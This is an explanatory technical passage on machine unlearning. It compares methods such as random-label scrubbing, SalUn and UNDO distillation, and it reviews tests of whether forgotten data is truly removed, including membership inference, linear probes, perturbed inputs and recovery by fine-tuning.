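Restricting which weights can change protects unrelated images more than it protects images similar to the forgotten one. Suppose the network computes four features, with values $(0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1)$ for the forgotten image, $(0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1)$ for a same-class neighbour and $(0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9)$ for an unrelated image. When all the weights can change, the neighbour's logits move 0.94 times as far as the forgotten image's, and the unrelated image's move 0.36 times as far. If only the weights on the first feature can change, the neighbour's ratio falls by about a sixth, to 0.78, and the unrelated image's falls by more than two-thirds, to 0.11.

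SalUn's benefit over plain random labels was mixed. When the forget set was the most memorised CIFAR-100 images, SalUn had 89.6% accuracy on the retain set, compared with 82.7%, but its accuracy on the forgotten images was higher, at 16.6% compared with 9.2%. On the other two forget sets, its test accuracy was slightly lower than that of plain random labels.

Tang and Khanna combine the results in a "tug-of-war" score. With $A_R$, $A_F$ and $A_T$ for accuracy on the retain set, forget set and test images, and a star for the retrained reference, the score is

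$$\big(1-(A_R^*-A_R)\big)\big(1-(A_F-A_F^*)\big)\big(1-(A_T^*-A_T)\big)$$

A model that matches retraining scores 100%. The table gives the scores by how strongly the model had memorised the forget set:

| Data and method | Most memorised | Intermediate | Least memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, random labels | 68.5% | 84.4% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-100, SalUn | 69.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| CIFAR-100, gradient ascent with retained data | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.7% |
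| ImageNet, random labels | 74.6% | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| ImageNet, SalUn | 45.0% | 71.8% | 95.0% |
| ImageNet, gradient ascent with retained data | 78.8% | 84.2% | 88.5% |

On ImageNet, SalUn came closest to retraining for the least memorised images but failed on the most memorised ones, where it still classified about two thirds of the forget set correctly. Freezing most of the weights seems to have protected too much. Cheng and Amiri found a similar limit with LoRA, which trains small added matrices in place of the full weights. When the trainable part was at most a fifth of the model's size, random labels left performance on the forget set at 70% to 80%, compared with 30% to 40% when the whole model was trainable.

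The score is too high for methods that forget too much, because it rises whenever accuracy on the forget set falls below the retrained reference's. If a difference in either direction counted as an error, the score for random labels on the least memorised CIFAR-100 images would drop from 72% to about 58%.

SalUn has another problem in the few-shot case. If it selects weights using the gradients of only five crossed sevens, it may find those that matter for these five images but miss those that matter for the other 295.

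**Sharpness-aware minimisation** (SAM) computes each gradient at nearby, deliberately worse weights, which steers training away from solutions that depend on very precise weights. Tang and Khanna found that an adaptive version raised the average score of random labels on CIFAR-100 from 75.1% to 77.0% but doubled the running time. A faster version, which reuses momentum from earlier steps, reached 79.1% and took about 25% longer than the original method.

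Tang and Khanna also propose Sharp MinMax, which uses SAM on the retained data for most of the weights and gradient ascent on the forget set for the rest. On CIFAR-100 it scored between 90% and 93% on all three forget sets, with test accuracy of 70% to 72%, compared with 61% to 63% for random labels. It was not the best method on CIFAR-10. Sharp MinMax doesn't use random labels, but its results show that much of the damage they do is avoidable.

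The pattern in the table is a reason to treat easy and hard examples differently. An example that a retrained model would classify correctly needs little or no scrubbing, and leaving it out of relearning may be enough. A strongly memorised example needs more. On ImageNet, using the best of the three methods for each forget set would have given an average score of 86.8%, compared with 83.8% for the best single method. On CIFAR-100, the same choice would have gained only 0.4 points.

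Finding out which examples are easy to forget takes a lot of computation. The memorisation score requires training many models with and without each image, but Tang and Khanna could use scores that earlier researchers had computed for these two datasets. An owner with new data needs a guide that takes less computation, such as the held-out images that Yu and colleagues use to weight each example. In the few-shot case, the owner can grade only the known examples, and the undiscovered crossed sevens may be easier or harder to forget than the five already found.

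## How to test whether the data has been forgotten

A model can stop giving an old answer and still contain most of what it learned, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether the data has been forgotten. Tests of confidence, internal features and nearby inputs reveal more. The most demanding test is to train the model further and see whether the forgotten material comes back. Each test needs a comparison with a model retrained without the forget set, because even that model can seem to remember the data.

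### Accuracy on the forget set

The simplest test measures the model's accuracy on the forget set against the original labels. The target is the retrained reference's accuracy on the same set, which can be far above zero unless the forget set is a whole class. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, Tran and Woo (2026) removed a random 30% of the training images in Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. A network retrained on the rest still classified 47.0% of the removed images correctly, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

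A network unlearned with random labels scored 51.2% on the forget set, close to that target. But its accuracy on the retain set was only 76.0%, compared with 93.0% for the retrained reference. Measuring only the forget set would have missed this damage.

If the old labels were wrong, the owner should count how often the model now gives each answer. For crossed sevens that were mislabeled as 2s, fewer 2s mean that the model makes the old mistake less often, but only the number of 7s shows whether it now classifies them as the retrained reference model does.

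The known examples make a poor test set in the few-shot case. Scrubbing trains directly on them, so they are the images most likely to look forgotten. There are also too few of them. A model that matched the retrained reference's 74.5% accuracy on crossed sevens would get at least three of five right about 89% of the time, so five images can't distinguish it from many worse models. Testing on a hundred new crossed sevens would reduce the standard error to about four percentage points.

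The reference model retrained without the data also gives unstable predictions. Yoon and colleagues found that these changed even more for excluded nines, which resemble both 4 and 7, than for excluded crossed sevens. It is safer to retrain several times and compare the unlearned model with the range of results.

### Membership inference

To run a membership inference attack, the tester collects the model's outputs for some images that were in the training data and some that were not. The tester then trains a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart and applies it to the forget examples. This can work because models are often more confident about images they trained on.

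Yoon and colleagues ran such an attack on models that were supposed to forget either the correctly labelled crossed sevens or every 9. The table shows how many of the forgotten images the attack classified as training data:

| Model | Crossed sevens | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% |
| Retrained reference | 100% | 100% |
| Kim and Woo's two-stage method | 100% | 55.3% |
| Scrubbing and relearning, all examples known | 82.5% | 19.8% |
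| Scrubbing and relearning, 3% known | 85.0% | 19.9% |
| Imitating an untrained model, all examples known | 30.0% | 13.2% |
| Imitating an untrained model, 3% known | 32.5% | 16.8% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that erasing the data is not enough to protect privacy, and that the model should behave like an untrained one. The scores barely change when only 3% of the forget set is known, which supports their few-shot claim.

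The attack is hard to accept as a test of forgetting because it seems to detect the network's confidence more than whether an example was in the training data. The network retrained without nines never answered 9, yet the attack classified every nine as training data. Yoon and colleagues don't report how often it made the same mistake on ordinary unseen digits, and a classifier that always answered "training data" would also score 100% on the retrained reference.

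They instead defend the measure by arguing that privacy requires a low score, because an attacker who searches for inputs that get confident answers may be able to reconstruct forgotten images. That risk is worth measuring, but it is separate from whether the model trained on the images. A company that deleted the data and retrained from scratch would still fail by this standard.

They warn against scrubbing without relearning for the same reason, since it often leaves the model with conspicuous low-entropy answers on forgotten images, but they give no attack results for scrubbing alone. Low entropy alone doesn't identify a forgotten image, because the retrained reference also seems to be confident about these images. A confident answer that is plainly wrong, such as a 99% probability of 4 on a clear picture of a 7, would be a better clue.

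In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) propose testing every attack on a reference model retrained without the removed data before using the attack to judge an unlearning method. They fine-tuned two small language models on 1,000 texts, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. They measured the attack by its AUC. A value far from 0.5 in either direction means the attack can separate removed texts from unseen ones.

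On abstracts of research papers, the retrained models had an AUC of about 0.47, close to chance. On passages from books, the AUC was 0.12 for one model and 0.26 for the other, so the attack seemed to detect texts that were never in the fine-tuning data. This was probably because the unseen passages came from a different population of books. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the unseen passages for the second model with unused ones from the same pool as the removed passages, the AUC rose to 0.52. For crossed sevens, the equivalent comparison is with unseen crossed sevens rather than unseen digits in general.

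A score near chance can also mean that unlearning has badly damaged the model. Gulati and Wunder tested seven strengths of gradient ascent combined with training on retained texts. Four of these strengths brought the average AUC to between 0.45 and 0.55, the range Gulati and Wunder counted as a pass. But those four also multiplied the model's perplexity on retained texts by at least 12.7. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss per token.

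Exact retraining doesn't hide which texts were deleted from someone who has both the old and the new model. Gulati and Wunder could separate deleted from retained texts with an AUC above 0.99 by comparing each text's loss before and after retraining. But they estimate that with one deleted text for every hundred others, between 37% and 79% of the texts flagged by their two best detectors would be deleted ones.

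### A separate target for every example

Errors on individual images can cancel out in an average, as SalUn's errors on common and rare classes did. Suppose the model gives the old label of each of two images a probability of 0.95, while a retrained model would give 0.80 for the first and 0.20 for the second. If each epoch of unlearning lowers the log-odds of both labels by 1, the first image reaches its target after 1.6 epochs and the second after 4.3. After three epochs both are at 0.49, so their average is close to the target average of 0.50 even though each is about 30 percentage points from its own target.

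Georgiev, Park and colleagues call this the "missing targets" problem and show it with SCRUB. They plot each example's unlearning quality as the algorithm runs. Examples reach their targets at different times, and many then overshoot while others are still improving, so no single stopping time suits them all.

For each example, Georgiev and colleagues compare the distribution of outputs across unlearned models with the distribution across retrained models. This requires many training runs, but it detects errors in opposite directions that would cancel out in an average.

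### Inside the model

Linear probes, which revealed shallow forgetting in the language-model experiments, also work for image classifiers. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) removed whole classes from image classifiers, then froze each network's features and trained a new final layer on all the classes, including the forgotten ones. This layer can recognise a forgotten class only if the features still distinguish it from the others.

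The table shows accuracy on the forgotten classes. After random labels, accuracy at the network's own output was below 1% in every row.

| Data and number of classes removed | Probe, original model | Probe, random labels | Probe, retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 class | 94.0% | 92.5% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 classes | 94.0% | 90.3% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 1 class | 75.0% | 79.0% | 85.2% |
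| CIFAR-100, 10 classes | 75.9% | 72.1% | 60.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 class | 60.8% | 58.0% | 46.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes | 66.1% | 57.8% | 30.4% |

The probe score should again be compared with the retrained reference rather than with zero, because features learned from nine kinds of object also help to recognise a tenth. A high score alone therefore doesn't prove that the model remembers the class. In five of the six rows, however, the score after random labels was 11 to 27 points above the reference.

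Gao and colleagues trace the difference to the final layer, where the output weights $w_k$ of class $k$ turn an image's features $h$ into the logit $w_k \cdot h$. In a fully trained network, the features of class $k$ cluster around an average $\mu_k$, and $w_k$ points in the same direction as $\mu_k$. Training can make $w_k \cdot \mu_k$ negative by rotating $w_k$ away from $\mu_k$, without changing the features.

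Experiments support this explanation. On CIFAR-10, training only the final layer on random labels reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% and left accuracy on the other classes at 93.4%. Training the whole network on random labels also gave 0% on the forgotten class, with 92.9% on the others. During whole-network training, output accuracy on the forgotten class fell to almost zero within the first few steps, while probe accuracy stayed high.

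Gao and colleagues then blocked this shortcut by setting each class's output weights to the average of that class's features. With that constraint, the network trained on random labels still correctly classified 80.7% of the images in the forgotten CIFAR-10 class.

Linear probes are trained on labelled examples of the forgotten class, so one objection is that they may teach the network something new. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, avoid this by training without real images. They draw random feature vectors and record which class the final layer assigns to each, and how confidently. The vectors classified most confidently keep the assigned class as their label, and those classified least confidently are labelled as the forgotten class. They train only the final layer on these vectors, then test it on real images.

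This brought back the forgotten class for several unlearning methods, and for some of them the recovery was stronger than for the retrained reference. Stronger recovery than the reference is better evidence of remaining knowledge than recovery alone.

Random labels can also destroy the model's features. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, removed 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes by training only on images from those classes, with random labels. Accuracy on the retained classes fell to 14.3%, compared with 76.0% for retraining.

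To compare features, they ran the same images through two networks and measured which pairs of images each network treats as similar. If $K$ and $L$ are the centred tables of these similarities, the score, called centred kernel alignment, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|L\|}$$

The similarity score is 1 when the two networks arrange the images in the same way. On pictures of household and office objects, the original model, with nothing removed, scored 0.90 against the retrained reference, while the randomly relabelled model scored 0.06.

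Task size seems to explain much of the contrast with Gao and colleagues' results, because Kim and colleagues' random labels also did well on CIFAR-10, judged by accuracy. Kim and colleagues had no retained data to protect the features, and relearning might have repaired some of the damage. When they instead gave each image its most likely label among the retained classes, accuracy was 1.0% on the forgotten classes and 79.5% on the retained ones. Even then, the features were closer to the original model's than to the retrained reference model's.

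These experiments all remove whole classes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that removing a single example would hardly change their similarity score. A more useful probe for crossed sevens would test whether they can be separated from genuine twos, with the retrained reference as a control.

### Slightly altered inputs

An unlearned model may treat a forgotten image correctly but still recognise slightly altered copies more often than a retrained model would. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, call this residual knowledge. For an image $x$ with label $y$, they define

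$$r_\tau(x,y) = \frac{\Pr[m(x')=y]}{\Pr[a(x')=y]}$$

where $m$ is the unlearned model, $a$ is the retrained one and $x'$ is a random copy of $x$ no further than $\tau$ away. If the unlearned model recognises 75 of 100 altered copies and the retrained model recognises 60, the ratio is 1.25. A ratio above 1 indicates residual knowledge, while a ratio below 1 suggests that the model has forgotten too much.

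On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge at a perturbation size of about 0.03. Some methods that did well on accuracy and membership inference still had ratios above 1. Hsu and colleagues propose adding gradient ascent on perturbed copies to the unlearning loss. This kept the ratio near 1 for very small perturbations and lowered it below 1 for larger ones.

They also argue that such disagreements are mathematically inevitable, but the theorem is less convincing than the measurements. It assumes that the two models already disagree on at least half of all possible inputs. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$ and a large enough perturbation, it also gives a lower bound of about 2 on a probability, which cannot exceed 1.

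Hsu and colleagues don't include random labels in their main experiments. They remark that gradient ascent can be seen as training on random labels, but the two methods have different gradients and stationary points. The low ratios they found for gradient ascent, which forgot far too much, are therefore a poor guide to scrubbing.

### Recovery by fine-tuning

To test how easily the old behaviour comes back, the tester briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model on forget examples with their old labels and measures how fast it improves. Any capable network will learn these examples eventually, so the tester gives the same training to a reference model retrained without the forget data and compares the speeds. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, repeat the test at several learning rates and use the fastest recovery, because an attacker could choose the best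 rate.

Hsu and colleagues removed half of one CIFAR-10 class and counted the training epochs it took for the loss on those images to come within 5% of the original model's. The retrained reference needed about 17 epochs. Gradient ascent combined with training on retained data came within five points of the reference on every measure of accuracy and membership, yet needed only one epoch. SCRUB needed more than 30, which suggests it had changed the model in a way that retraining would not.

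For random labels, the most direct evidence comes from Tran and Woo, who add up the remaining error over $K$ steps of fine-tuning:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{K}\big[\Phi(w_t)-\Phi(w^*)\big]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the error on the forget set, $w_t$ are the weights after $t$ steps, and $w^*$ are the weights of a model fully trained on the forget set. A small total means fast recovery. Random labels, fine-tuning on retained data and SCRUB all matched the retrained reference's accuracy fairly well. But Tran and Woo found them more vulnerable to recovery than their own method, which combines gradient ascent with noise in the weights.

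The total mixes the speed of recovery with the error at the start, so a model that forgot too much can get a high score. SalUn scored well on this measure, but its accuracy on retained Tiny-ImageNet images was only 56.9%. SCRUB may have scored badly because it started with 64.2% accuracy on the removed images, compared with 47.0% for the retrained reference. The goal should be to match the reference's recovery rather than delay it as long as possible.

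The result can also depend on the optimizer. When Tran and Woo removed nudity from an image generator and then fine-tuned with Adam, adding gradient ascent and noise made the harmful material come back faster. Their theory had predicted the opposite for plain gradient descent.

**A model can match the outputs of one that never saw the data and still relearn the data faster.** Lee and colleagues trained one small language model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two barely differed. When they fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The difference therefore came from what remained in the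 bilingual model's weights.

The result was the same for arithmetic, where the model was supposed to forget multiplication and division. Both models would have passed tests that only compare outputs.

Lee and colleagues also tested three practical unlearning methods, all of which were easy to reverse. One is closest to scrubbing because it trains the model towards equal probabilities for every possible token, as random labels drawn from all classes do on average.

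A model can sometimes recover what it unlearned without retraining on the forget examples. Dehghani and colleagues cite work by Siddiqui and colleagues in which fine-tuning on retained data alone reversed the unlearning of individual images. Relearning after scrubbing also trains on retained data, so the owner should test the model after relearning as well as after scrubbing, and again after any later update.

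### Distillation after unlearning

Lee and colleagues used the result with the third network to make unlearning harder to reverse. They first unlearned the unwanted material with an ordinary method, then used that model as the teacher for a student network, which started from random weights and learned to match the teacher's outputs. Kim and Woo also used distillation, but their teacher was the original model.

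Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation. A cheaper version, called UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$w_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard. With $\alpha = 0$ the student starts as the unlearned model, and with $\alpha = 1$ none of the old weights remain. The student then trains on the teacher's outputs until it recovers the teacher's behaviour. A larger $\alpha$ makes the forgotten material harder to recover but requires more training.

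At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted recovery as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining took. It needed only about 0.01% of the pretraining data to be labelled as wanted or unwanted, so it is attractive when filtering the whole dataset is impossible. But the reduction in computation is small compared with what scrubbing is meant to achieve, and the student model still needs a large amount of unlabelled training data.

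Distillation also preserves the teacher's mistakes. If the effect of scrubbing has not spread to the undiscovered crossed sevens, the teacher will still classify them as twos, and the student will learn to do the same from any that remain in its training data. The owner should test the teacher on new crossed sevens before distilling it.

### Combining the tests

A model should pass several tests at once, because each can miss something. For every model, Gulati and Wunder require a membership inference AUC between 0.45 and 0.55 and a rise in perplexity of at most 10% on both retained and unseen texts. They also measure how far the loss has moved compared with retraining:

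$$\text{shift}(P) = \frac{\mathcal{L}_u(P)-\mathcal{L}_o(P)}{\mathcal{L}_r(F)-\mathcal{L}_o(F)}$$

The subscripts stand for the unlearned, original and retrained models, and $P$ is either the forget set or the retain set. To pass, a model needs a shift of at least 0.5 on the forget set and between −0.2 and 0.2 on the retain set. Suppose retraining raises the loss on the forget set from 2.0 to 2.5, and unlearning raises it to 2.3. The shift is 0.6, which passes. If the loss on the retain set also rises by 0.15, the shift there is 0.3 and the model fails.

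Small shifts mean little. Ordinary further training, with nothing deleted, produced a shift of 0.13 on removed abstracts.

Gulati and Wunder tested gradient ascent with retained data, NPO with retained data, and SCRUB. No configuration passed every check. Gradient ascent changed the model too little when weak and damaged it when strong. One setting met the limits on shift and perplexity when averaged over three runs, but only one run met both, and none passed the membership inference check. These results don't show that scrubbing would fail, because they didn't test random labels, the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and the thresholds are engineering choices.

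An owner who can't retrain the real model can practice on a smaller one. If they plant a similar fault in a small dataset, they know the whole forget set and can feasibly retrain without it, so they can check the tests and choose the settings there. The results may not carry over to the real model, but the owner can rule out any test that the retrained model fails.

Which checks matter most depends on the purpose:

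- For privacy, compare each example's outputs with those of several retrained models, and treat unusually low confidence as a warning too. Run membership inference against unseen examples of the same kind, after checking the attack on a retrained reference. Test slightly altered copies, and delete the old model and its checkpoints.
- For wrong labels, collect new examples of the fault and count both the old wrong answer and the correct one. Check the neighbours separately, which here means genuine twos and ordinary sevens. Repeat the test after relearning, when undiscovered examples could have brought the fault back. Membership inference adds little here.
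- For unwanted behaviour, test new cases that differ from the known examples, then try recovery by fine-tuning at several learning rates and with more than one optimizer. This matters most if outsiders will be able to train the model. If the behaviour returns much faster than in a model that never learned it, consider distillation or retraining on filtered data.
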